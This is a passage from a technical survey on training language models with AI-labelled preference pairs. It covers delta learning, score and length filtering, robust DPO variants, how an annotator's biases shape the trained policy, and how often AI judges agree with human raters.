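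### Learning from two weak models

Geng and colleagues built their delta learning hypothesis on this effect. According to the hypothesis, a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, even if both are worse than what it already writes. They first tested this by removing the stronger models' responses from UltraFeedback. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0. DPO on the same responses, paired with the rejected ones, raised the average to 59.0.

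They then applied the idea to the Tulu 3 starting model that Pan and colleagues used. A small model wrote every chosen response, a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response, and no annotator compared the responses.

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
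| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Tulu 3's pairs, labeled by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 57.5, about the same as the starting model, and scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2. The policy trained on its responses scored twice that, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a policy can't do better than the chosen responses it was trained on.

The smaller model sometimes wrote the better response, so some of the labels were wrong. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the two Qwen models, and its labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, no better than training on the size rule's labels.

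They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight for each input feature. A student model learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. Both teachers' weights may be mostly wrong, but the stronger teacher's are closer to the correct ones, so subtracting the weaker teacher's weights from them leaves a direction that is partly toward the correct weights and partly error. With many features, this error is unlikely to line up with the student's own mistakes, so the student improves for a limited amount of training, even beyond both teachers.

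### Does a quality threshold settle the conflict?

The two studies seem to give opposite advice. Pan and colleagues would spend a budget on the best possible chosen responses, while Geng and colleagues used a small model and matched the results of a dataset whose chosen responses were much better. Another experiment in the delta learning paper suggests a way to reconcile the two.

Geng and colleagues built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Policies improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than the starting model, helped less than expected from their rating gap. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the starting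 model's own, improving them further made little difference.

This threshold could explain much of the conflict. UltraFeedback's original responses came from models available in 2023, and many of the lower-ranked ones are probably worse than the Tulu 3 starting model's own. Below that level, both studies find that improving the chosen response helps. The results on gap size are also compatible, since the gaps that Pan and colleagues compared may all have been wide enough already.

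The results do not fit the threshold explanation perfectly. When the worst response was the rejected one, moving the chosen response from high to best raised the win rate by 5.6 points, the largest gain in the series. If the threshold were at the starting model's level, the largest gains should come at lower ranks, unless even the high-ranked responses fall below it. Pan and colleagues give no reward score for the starting model's own responses, so it is unclear where the threshold falls among their ranks. The choice of benchmark may also contribute to the mismatch. Across the same range of chosen responses, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose by only about one point, and Geng and colleagues based their conclusion on an average dominated by tests of this kind.

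The source of the rejected responses also matters. Pan and colleagues show that if the current policy writes them, DPO with a small β is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The policy samples each response in proportion to its probability, so the updates that lower these probabilities mostly cancel out. In their experiments, the two methods had similar win rates on UltraFeedback, 37.6% and 35.8%. A developer who uses the policy's own responses as the rejected ones therefore needs chosen responses that are better than the policy's. This is less important when a weaker model writes the rejected responses.

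The policy's own responses can still be useful. In another test, the team sampled eight responses from the starting model for 10% of the prompts and took the highest-scoring one for each. If it scored higher than the existing chosen response, it became the chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected response. This raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, a bigger gain than any from widening the gap. Replacing 20% of the pairs did no better, and the gain was only about two points when the original data had weaker chosen responses.

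### Olmo 3 and the limits of delta learning

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning to improve reasoning in Olmo 3, its family of open models. It had already fine-tuned the models on written reasoning from stronger models. Further fine-tuning on reasoning from Qwen3 32B made the results worse, so more imitation seemed unlikely to help much. The institute kept Qwen3's responses as the chosen ones, paired them with much worse responses, and trained with DPO.

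For the 32-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on the AIME 2025 math competition from 66.2 to 70.7 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8 to 81.9. But it lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 83.9 to 80.6. The developers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which they found worked better after DPO than directly after fine-tuning.

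A positive gap does not always help. When Geng and colleagues trained the Tulu 3 model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, Tulu 3 became worse. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are much better than the policy's own, DPO teaches the policy to avoid good answers.

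Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) report a more general problem in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took the preference data for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which an LLM judge had labeled responses from many models, and regenerated the responses with one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised the OLMo 2 model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the regenerated data lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several such pairs. Six other small and mid-sized models also did better with the original data.

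They attribute this to differences in style. Suppose the larger model uses headings in a share p₁ of its responses, and the smaller one in a share p₂. Someone who sees only whether each response has headings can then guess which one is marked as chosen with accuracy

1/2 + 1/2 · |p₁ − p₂|

If one model shows a habit in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, the habit predicts the label with 75% accuracy. More data does not help, because the same difference recurs in every batch. The policy can reduce its loss by copying the larger model's habits, and the experiment with bold headings shows how much DPO can amplify a habit. When many models write the responses, those from a model that uses headings more often are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so the habit predicts the label less well. Using more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the lost performance for most of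 the policies tested.

The comparison with the original data changes the judge and the responses as well as the number of models, so it doesn't show that style caused all of the loss. Some of the pairs, such as OLMo 2 32B over 7B, may also have been too strong for a 1-billion-parameter policy, as the 72-over-32 pairs were for Tulu 3. Geng and colleagues got good results from a second starting model, OLMo 2 7B, with their pair of small Qwen models. Delta learning evidently works with some pairs of models and fails with others, and developers can't yet predict which will work. Curci and colleagues note that the Olmo 3 developers found size-based and judge-labeled pairs complementary.

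### Filtering pairs by score and length

After forming pairs, developers often discard some of them. A score-gap threshold removes pairs with similar scores, which are the most likely to be mislabeled. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) gives some evidence that a small set of clear pairs can be enough. On reasoning tasks, DPO with the 5,000 pairs that differed most in reasoning quality did about as well as DPO with all 16,500, and even 1,000 pairs improved on the starting model. Two responses can differ widely in reasoning quality, for example in how well each step follows from the last, without the rejected one being an abnormal failure.

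For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues took the best and worst of four responses and kept the pair only if it met three conditions.

| Condition | Helpfulness prompts (scores 1–10) | Safety prompts (scores 1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen response | At least 7 | At least 4 |
| Gap between the scores | At least 2 | At least 1 |
| Length of the longer answer relative to the shorter | At most 1.5 times | At most 1.5 times |

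The minimum score excludes prompts whose best response is poor or, for safety prompts, safe but useless. The rejected response can still be good, since a pair with scores of 10 and 8 passes. If several responses tie for the lowest score, a prompt can supply up to two pairs.

The length condition limits the effect of the judge's bias toward longer answers. It applies only to the final answers, not to the written reasoning before them. However, it also removes pairs in which one answer is longer for good reason.

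A gap threshold tends to remove prompts that the policy answers consistently, whether well or badly. This may explain why one source of math prompts supplied 5,000 pairs for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model at low reasoning effort but only 874 at high effort. With more reasoning, the four answers may have been right more often and so received similar scores. A limit on total length could also have removed some of the longest responses.

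### Eight answers under three rules

The prompt about the blue sky shows how much the rule can matter. The table adds four answers to the earlier ones, with made-up reward model scores.

| Answer | Content | Score | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Accurate, then three paragraphs on sunsets and Mars | 2.4 | 150 |
| A | Accurate and simple | 2.1 | 29 |
| E | Accurate, with a comparison to a pinball machine | 1.7 | 40 |
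| F | Accurate but muddled | 1.2 | 34 |
| B | Accurate but too hard for the child | 0.9 | 16 |
| G | False: air is a blue gas | −0.4 | 24 |
| C | False: the sky reflects the sea | −1.4 | 9 |
| H | One sentence repeated up to the length limit | −6.5 | 400 |

Pairing the best response with the worst gives D over H. This pair mainly teaches the policy to avoid endless repetition, which it may hardly ever produce. Choosing the rejected response closest to μ − 2σ doesn't help with so few responses. The mean is 0, but H alone raises the standard deviation to about 2.7, so the target is about −5.5 and H is still the closest response.

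The five-response shortcut uses the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected one. If the five are A to E, the pair is D over C. The rejected answer is now a believable mistake, but the chosen one is almost 17 times as long, so the policy learns to prefer length along with accuracy. The shortcut also gives less protection here than with 200 responses, because H has a 5 in 8 chance of being among the five.

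For the third rule, suppose the developer considers every pair and borrows LLM-jp-4's limits, a gap of at least 2 and a length ratio of at most 1.5. Of the 28 pairs, 15 have a wide enough gap, and only A over G also passes the length filter. These two answers differ mainly in whether they are true. LLM-jp-4's own procedure would drop this prompt because it picks the best and worst responses before it filters. It would select D and H, and H is 2.7 times as long as D.

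## What a policy learns from a proxy's labels

The DPO derivation began with a hidden reward r that governs people's choices. When a model labels the pairs, its reward r̂ replaces r. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, let s = r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) be the gap in the annotator's reward, and u the corresponding gap in the policy's implicit reward. Training changes u, and what the policy learns depends on the value of u that minimizes the loss.

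### The policy inherits the annotator's reward

Suppose first that the annotator chooses at random, picking y₁ with the Bradley-Terry probability p = σ(s). The average DPO loss on the pair is then

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u)

Its slope with respect to u is σ(u) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(u) = p, which means u = s. If this holds for every pair of responses to a prompt, then β log(π/π_ref) and r̂ differ only by a constant, and the ideal policy is

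π̂(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β)

People's reward does not appear in this formula. To see what difference that makes, write the annotator's reward as r̂(y) = r(y) + δ(y), where δ(y) is its error on response y. If π* is the ideal policy for people's reward, then

π̂(y) ∝ π*(y) · exp(δ(y)/β)

In other words, the proxy's labels lead to the policy that people's labels would have produced, reweighted by the exponential of the annotator's error.

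An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out when two responses are compared, just as β log Z did in the derivation. An annotator that scores all poems too low by the same amount therefore doesn't affect the policy, but one that scores only short poems too low does.

An LLM judge's verdicts may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO still gives the same policy as RLHF with the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward, as long as a finite best fit exists. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at the same rate, the best fit gives the three responses equal rewards, and the policy learns nothing from the cycle. The most common kind of AI label, however, has no finite best fit.

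### When the higher score always wins

A reward model gives a response the same score every time, and developers usually mark the higher-scoring response as chosen. That response then wins with probability 1, however small the gap in score, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the two responses grows toward infinity, as it does with a single human vote.

A deterministic annotator gives a pair the same label every time, so repeated labeling doesn't show how close the preference is, as collecting more human votes eventually would.

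In the blue-sky example, the reward model scored the long answer D 0.3 above the simple answer A, and A 3.5 above the false answer C. With randomly drawn labels, the ideal policy would have u = 0.3 for D over A and u = 3.5 for A over C. At β = 0.1, a u of 0.3 multiplies the odds of D against A by e³, or about 20, compared with the reference model. With deterministic labels, both values of u would be infinite.

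Real training stops early, but this doesn't recover the lost information. DPO weights a pair by u and not by s, so it pushes equally hard on close and clear pairs with the same u. Suppose training stops when u = 1 for both pairs. The policy then gives D a 73% chance of beating A, which is too high, and A a 73% chance of beating C, which is too low. The odds of D against A have grown by a factor of about 22,000 instead of 20.

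Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three possible responses and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top response, regardless of the KL penalty's strength. They suggest that RLHF is less vulnerable because its reward model is usually regularized and so never reaches the infinite reward gaps that such labels imply. A developer who labels pairs with a reward model already has finite scores, but loses this protection by recording only the winner.

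### Losses with a finite target

Several losses keep the margin finite. The table gives each loss's formula for one pair, without constant factors, and the value of u that minimizes it.

| Method | Loss on a pair | D over A (s = 0.3) | A over C (s = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, winner only | −log σ(u) | infinite | infinite |
| IPO | (u − 1/2)² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | −(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
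| DPO with soft labels | −p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u), with p = σ(s) | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Reward model distillation | (u − s)² | 0.3 | 3.5 |

IPO's target of 0.5 applies to a pair on its own. When a dataset compares many responses with one another, the targets conflict, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that IPO's compromise is to make each response's implicit reward equal, up to a constant, to its average win rate against the other responses. With a deterministic annotator, that win rate depends only on the response's rank. If a dataset compared all eight blue-sky answers equally often, the implicit rewards of neighbors in the ranking would differ by 1/8. D and A, whose scores differ by 0.3, would be as far apart as C and the endlessly repetitive answer H, whose scores differ by 5.1.

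*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out an odd consequence of this. If the dataset compared only neighbors in the ranking, IPO would put the best and worst of the eight answers 3.5 apart. Adding the other 21 comparisons, which all agree with the ranking, would reduce the distance to 0.875.

Conservative DPO comes from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, a co-developer of DPO. It treats every label as wrong with probability ε, and its loss is lowest at u = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1. Once u passes this point, the gradient reverses and training lowers u. Like IPO on a single pair, the method has the same target whether the two responses are close in quality or one is clearly better.

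Soft labels give each pair its own target, p. It can be computed from a reward model's score gap, or from an LLM judge's token probabilities or share of votes over repeated runs. The policy can then reach u = s without sampling labels, but only if the scores are on the right scale. A gap of 0.5 between two rubric ratings is not a log-odds of 0.5, and doubling every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β. Deterministic labels avoid this problem because they depend only on which score is higher.

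*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead replaces each response's probability in the DPO loss with a geometric average of both responses' probabilities, weighted by p, which multiplies u by 2p − 1. This factor is 0.15 for D over A and 0.94 for A over C, so close pairs have much less influence. The loss is still lowest at an infinite margin for any p above one half, so the method slows the growth of u without stopping it. With soft labels simulated by language models, the method consistently beat the baselines on summarization, dialogue and planning.

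*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) also keeps the infinite target but uses the scores to direct training toward clear pairs. Its loss is −log σ(u − Δ), where the offset Δ grows with the score gap. If Δ equals the gap, then once both pairs reach u = 3.5, A over C still has a gradient weight of 0.5, while D over A has 0.04. In a test on writing positive film reviews, the method produced between 66% and 100% of the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence, depending on the number of pairs. The same sentiment classifier labeled the training pairs and measured the reward, so the test shows that the method follows the classifier more efficiently, but not whether the classifier's labels are correct.

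A developer who has only the winners can try to estimate how reliable each label is. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, derive how much to soften a randomly drawn label. More softening makes the gradient less noisy but more biased. By their squared-error measure, the best ε is 2p(1 − p), or 0.49 for D over A and 0.06 for A over C. Since p is unknown, their algorithm tracks how often labels contradict the policy's predictions at each level of confidence. The result is deliberately cautious, so a response that people prefer 80% of the time ends up with a predicted probability of 68%. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) has a similar aim and penalizes overconfidence where the preference signal is weak.

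### Regression on the annotator's scores

Reward model distillation, the method that Fisch and colleagues propose, drops the labels altogether. The policy learns to match the annotator's score gap directly, with the loss

(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) − u)²

The order of the two responses doesn't matter, and the developer can compute all the scores once before training. If the data cover every possible response, the policy that minimizes this loss also maximizes the RLHF objective with reward r̂. The proof doesn't require the scores to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

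Soft labels have the same ideal target as regression, but an error adds less loss when the outcome is already clear. If u falls short of the score gap by 1, the extra loss is about six times larger for D over A than for A over C. Under the squared loss, both errors add the same amount. This makes regression better at preserving large score differences, but also more sensitive to outliers. The score gap between D and H is 8.9, so at β = 0.1 the two log ratios would have to differ by 89.

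A pessimistic version of the method uses several reward models. For each batch, it trains the policy on the reward model whose score gaps the policy already matches best, and it adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Fisch and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, this guards against the worst of the plausible reward models.

The experiments used pairs of Reddit summaries, all relabeled by an "oracle" reward model trained on human comparisons. Each training set contained 30,000 of these pairs, and the share in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across sets. When that share was at most half, all the distillation methods scored higher with the oracle than DPO and IPO did. Distillation from an ensemble of five reward models, trained on subsets with different proportions of longer winners, generally did best, but distillation from a single reward model did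 best when longer summaries won more than 60% of the time.

These results are limited evidence about the effects of faulty annotators. The oracle supplied every label and also judged the results, so no label was wrong by the test's own standard. Only the selection of pairs was skewed, and the ensemble could correct for that because the data still contained pairs of both kinds. If the annotator's labels favored long summaries, reward models trained on them could all learn that bias. On a dialogue dataset without an added bias, the gain was small. With Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble's policy won 49.7% of comparisons with the DPO policy and lost 46.9%.

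### Random errors shrink the gap

All of these methods aim at the annotator's preferences. Whether that is good enough depends on the kind of errors the annotator makes.

Suppose that people's reward for one response is 2 points higher than for another, so that the better one should win 88.1% of the time. If something flips 10% of the labels at random, it wins

0.9 × 88.1% + 0.1 × 11.9% = 80.5%

of the time. This corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.805/0.195), or about 1.42. The gap is smaller but points in the same direction, as it does for any flip rate below one half. Two equally good responses still look equal, because flipping half of their labels' wins and half of their losses changes nothing on average.

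*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that with a flip rate of ε, its corrected method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. The last column of the table below uses this result to give the extra data needed to make up for the flips.

| Labels flipped | Apparent gap (true gap 2) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1× |
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.6× |
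| 20% | 0.99 | 2.8× |
| 40% | 0.31 | 25× |

Their method, robust DPO, undoes the average effect of the flips. With L(u) = −log σ(u) for the ordinary DPO loss, the corrected loss is

((1 − ε) · L(u) − ε · L(−u)) / (1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO corrects for a known rate of random error. Averaged over the random flips, its loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels, so the ideal gap in the example returns to 2. Conservative DPO, which limits overconfidence, has a plus sign where robust DPO has a minus sign, and it moves the gap the other way. With ε = 0.1, it shrinks the apparent gap from 1.42 to 1.07, so a developer who confuses the two methods could make the problem worse.

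In experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, robust DPO outperformed the other methods when trained on noisy labels. They had GPT-2 Large write endings for film reviews. They then labeled 10,000 training pairs with a sentiment classifier and flipped each label with a probability of 40%. The same classifier scored new reviews from the trained policies, giving more positive text higher scores. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. On a dialogue dataset with an unknown error rate, robust DPO with ε set to 0.1 improved the win rate of Llama 2 7B by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

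Robust DPO needs the flip rate ε as an input, and its guarantee assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. It also fits deterministic labels poorly. If the same response always wins, the corrected loss has no lower bound, and its gradient does not shrink to zero as the margin u grows. For ε = 0.1, the correction adds 0.125 to the gradient weight of every pair, whatever its margin.

### Systematic errors change the policy's goal

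Now suppose that the annotator judges quality perfectly but adds 0.5 to its score for every 100 extra words. Of two equally good answers, one 100 words longer than the other, it would pick the longer one 62% of the time with randomly drawn labels. That looks like a mild fault, since only 12 labels in 100 have moved from the shorter answer to the longer one. But the ideal policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by

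exp(0.5/0.1) = e⁵ ≈ 148

With 200 extra words, the factor is about 22,000.

The same bonus would reverse the ranking of D and A. D, at 150 words, is 121 words longer than A, which earns it a bonus of about 0.6. The reward model put D ahead by 0.3, so without the bonus A would lead by 0.3. Relative to the reference model, a policy trained on people's preferences would multiply the odds of A over D by about 20, while one trained on the annotator's labels would divide them by about 20.

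More data can't correct this kind of error, because additional labels only make the estimate of r̂ more precise. A developer can lower β to make up for gaps that random errors have shrunk, but that also amplifies the length bonus. Raising β to 0.5 reduces the factor for 100 extra words from 148 to 2.7, but also weakens the effect of real differences in quality.

Deterministic labels make systematic errors worse when two responses are close in quality. With randomly drawn labels, a bonus of 0.1 for using headings would raise a response's chance of beating an equally good one without headings to only 52%. If the higher score always wins, the response with headings wins every time. In pairs with a larger difference in quality, the bonus doesn't change the winner, so its influence depends on how many close pairs the dataset contains.

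The remedies for random errors don't remove systematic ones. Soft labels and regression reproduce the length bonus accurately, and robust DPO corrects only for flips that are unrelated to the text. A method that looks for suspicious labels might catch some systematic errors. *PLC-DPO* (August 2026) uses the gap between the policy and the reference model to decide whether to treat each label as correct, flipped or a tie. But once the policy has learned to prefer length, the method will probably treat labels that favor length as correct.

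### What the ideal solution requires

The formula for π̂ describes an ideal solution, in which the data compare all the responses a policy could give and the policy is flexible enough to match every score gap. Neither condition holds when training a real language model.

The coverage assumption fails if a developer keeps only the best and worst of the eight blue-sky answers, because the dataset then contains just one pair for this prompt, D over H. Fisch and colleagues prove that when no response appears in more than one pair, DPO's loss is minimized by any policy that gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response a probability above zero. A policy that never gives the repetitive answer H, gives the correct answer D 1% of the time and otherwise claims that the sky reflects the sea would therefore be optimal. The value of β affects only how fast training approaches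 such a solution. Reward model distillation would fix the ratio between the probabilities of D and H at a finite value, but it would still not directly constrain the probability of the false answer.

In a simplified model that ignores word order, Fisch and colleagues also show that DPO can move probability toward text that endlessly repeats the word most overrepresented in the chosen response. The chosen response loses probability, and loses it faster if it is similar to the rejected one.

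Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give an even simpler example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. A prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other y₂ to y₁. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy has changed the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ by the same factor from the reference model. If the reference model gives them equal probability, a policy that splits its answers evenly between them minimizes the loss, but so does one that almost always gives the third response, which has no label. The researchers then trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability from those two sequences to ones outside the data.

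Pan and colleagues emphasize the opposite risk, that training doesn't directly raise the probability of a very good response that is missing from the data. A language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so training on D and H also changes the probabilities of the other six answers. Those changes depend on how the model generalizes, which the formula doesn't describe. Sampling the training responses from the policy helps, because the data then include the kinds of answers the policy tends to give.

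The assumption about flexibility matters because a limited policy may learn some parts of the annotator's reward better than others. In the over-optimization study, the researchers tested how well a response's length predicted its implicit reward. Length explained more of the reward in a 1-billion-parameter model than in models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion. It also explained more when a stricter KL penalty kept the policy close to the reference model. They suggest that a policy relies on simple features when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model.

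A policy can therefore acquire a bias that its annotator doesn't have. In the summary data that Fisch and colleagues used, the oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs, perhaps partly because longer summaries covered more of the original post. A policy that could detect only length would learn to give the longer summary an advantage of log(0.61/0.39), or 0.45. At β = 0.1, that would multiply the longer summary's odds by nearly 90, even if the oracle had judged the summaries entirely on their content.

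## How often AI labels agree with people

A policy learns its annotator's preferences, including its errors, so developers want to know how closely those preferences match people's. They usually check this by having people and the annotator label the same pairs, then counting how often both choose the same response. Choosing at random gives 50% agreement, or about 33% if raters can also call a tie.

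Some studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When two labels are equally common, 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. The correction for chance agreement matters more when one label dominates. Two raters who each mark 90% of responses as harmless at random will agree about 82% of the time, but their kappa will be about zero.

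### Why the ceiling is below 100%

People disagree with one another, so no annotator can match all of them. Suppose that most people prefer one response in each pair, and that each person independently picks it with probability q. Two people then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

With q = 0.8, two people agree 68% of the time. An annotator that always picked the majority's choice would agree with a single person 80% of the time, the highest rate possible. It would therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, but this only requires knowing the majority view, not superhuman judgment.

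The result also depends on how many people supply the reference label. With q = 0.8, a majority vote of three people picks the generally preferred response 90% of the time. A judge exactly as reliable as one person would match that vote 74% of the time, but would match a single person only 68% of the time. Comparing the judge's 74% with the 68% agreement between two people makes the judge look better than a person, even though it is equally reliable. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports this effect in its own data. On one rubric, five LLM judges seemed to beat the human level when scored against the average of three raters, but fell below it when both comparisons used individual raters.

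### The early studies

The best-known figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85% of votes, and two people agreed on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4's 85% is close to the ceiling of about 89% that the formula above gives when two people agree 81% of the time.

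GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the chatbots being compared were evenly matched, and nearly 100% of the time when they were very unequal. This matters for preference training because both responses often come from the same policy and may be close in quality. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental coach, cites the study for agreement of over 80% on general chat, but adds that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise.

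In two other studies from 2023, AI labels also matched human labels about as often as people matched each other, though the rates were lower. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues built simulated annotators from prompted language models. These matched the majority of human raters 65% of the time, while an individual rater matched the majority of the others 66% of the time. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, labels from Google's PaLM 2 matched human labels on up to 78% of summary pairs and 69% of pairs from helpful dialogue. The team that collected the summary comparisons had found 73% agreement among its own researchers and 77% between researchers and hired raters.

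These numbers are for models that are now three years old. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 newer models and found that most had faded or disappeared within 15 months of publication. Of ten findings about models as judges and raters, only three had held up or grown stronger.

### Equal agreement, different errors

A single agreement figure also doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose a quarter of the prompts in a dataset ask for an explanation that suits a child, such as why the sky is blue. Two annotators each label 1,000 pairs and match people's choices on 750. The first annotator's errors are spread randomly across the dataset, while the second's all fall on the prompts for children, where it always picks the answer that is too technical.

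| Agreement | Random errors | Errors on prompts for children |
|---|---|---|
| With people, all prompts | 75% | 75% |
| With people, prompts for children | 75% | 0% |
| With people, other prompts | 75% | 100% |
| With its own labels on a second run | 62.5% | 100% |

About four times as many pairs would compensate for the random errors but not for the systematic ones, which would train a policy to give children technical answers. Measuring agreement separately for each type of prompt shows whether the errors are random or systematic, if the developer thinks of the right way to divide the prompts.

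Running the annotator twice and comparing its labels would favor the annotator with the more damaging errors, because that annotator is perfectly consistent. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes a real case of two small judge models whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with people's. Nine people rated the same material, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them can't explain the models' weak correlation with people.

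### Agreement by task

In recent measurements, AI labels often agree with people's labels when the rubric covers something a reader can check. The table combines results from three benchmarks. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), which tests AI agents on data that change over time, a person and DeepSeek-V4-Flash labeled the same 300 answers. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an LLM judge decided whether responses showed particular undesirable behaviors. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared LLM judges with the combined labels of five experts.

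| Judgment | AI–human agreement | Kappa | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of each claim (*TimeSage-EV*) | 98.4% | 0.92 | – |
| Coverage of key points (*TimeSage-EV*) | 94.5% | 0.88 | – |
| Quality of the analysis (*TimeSage-EV*) | 76.0% | 0.67 | – |
| Undesirable behavior, yes or no (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 86.7% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Validity of a law (*Scientific Laws*) | 92% | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
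| Memorization (*Scientific Laws*) | 89% | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Structure, five levels (*Scientific Laws*) | 66.7% | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

In the last row, raw agreement understates how close the judge came to the experts. The judge's score matched the experts' exactly only two-thirds of the time, but it was within one level on 98.5% of items. The kappa in that row gives partial credit for near misses. The experts' combined label is easier to match than a single expert's, although the judge's kappa with each expert was 0.66 to 0.88.

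Agreement is lower on the quality ratings in *TimeSage-EV*, which are more subjective than its other two measures, but the measures also differ in other ways. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* offers a cleaner comparison because the same LLM judges and the same people rated the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, which raters could largely verify, the correlation between judges and people was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation between people. On two subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% of the correlation between people.

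Ties complicate comparisons of open-ended work. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and two LLM judges compared research ideas on 150 items. GPT-5.6 Sol gave exactly the same verdict as a person 63.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 65.0% of the time, while two people agreed 44.0% of the time. Raters chose opposite ideas at most 10% of the time in every pairing, so most disagreements were apparently over whether either idea was better. A developer who discards ties would see much higher agreement on the remaining pairs.

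Reported agreement is lower for reward models. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten reward models matched people's choices between two responses 59% to 65% of the time on PPE, a reward model benchmark. It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to model error without a figure for how often people agree with each other on those pairs.

A judge can also be good at ranking models but poor at labeling individual responses. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of 300 samples of model behavior. For single samples, the correlation ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, even though the researchers chose samples with a wide spread of scores. Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models improved agreement substantially, because much of the error cancels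 out. Leaderboards benefit from this averaging, but labeling a preference pair requires judging two particular responses correctly.

### Judging safety research proposals

Agreement is especially low for research judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

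At first, the researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance. Agreement was 68% for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Requiring the scores to differ by at least two points added about 15 percentage points. The final benchmark applies all these filters and has 92 pairs, each labeled by one confident researcher. Excluding ties, researchers who had not taken part in that person's discussion matched the labels an estimated 77% of the time.

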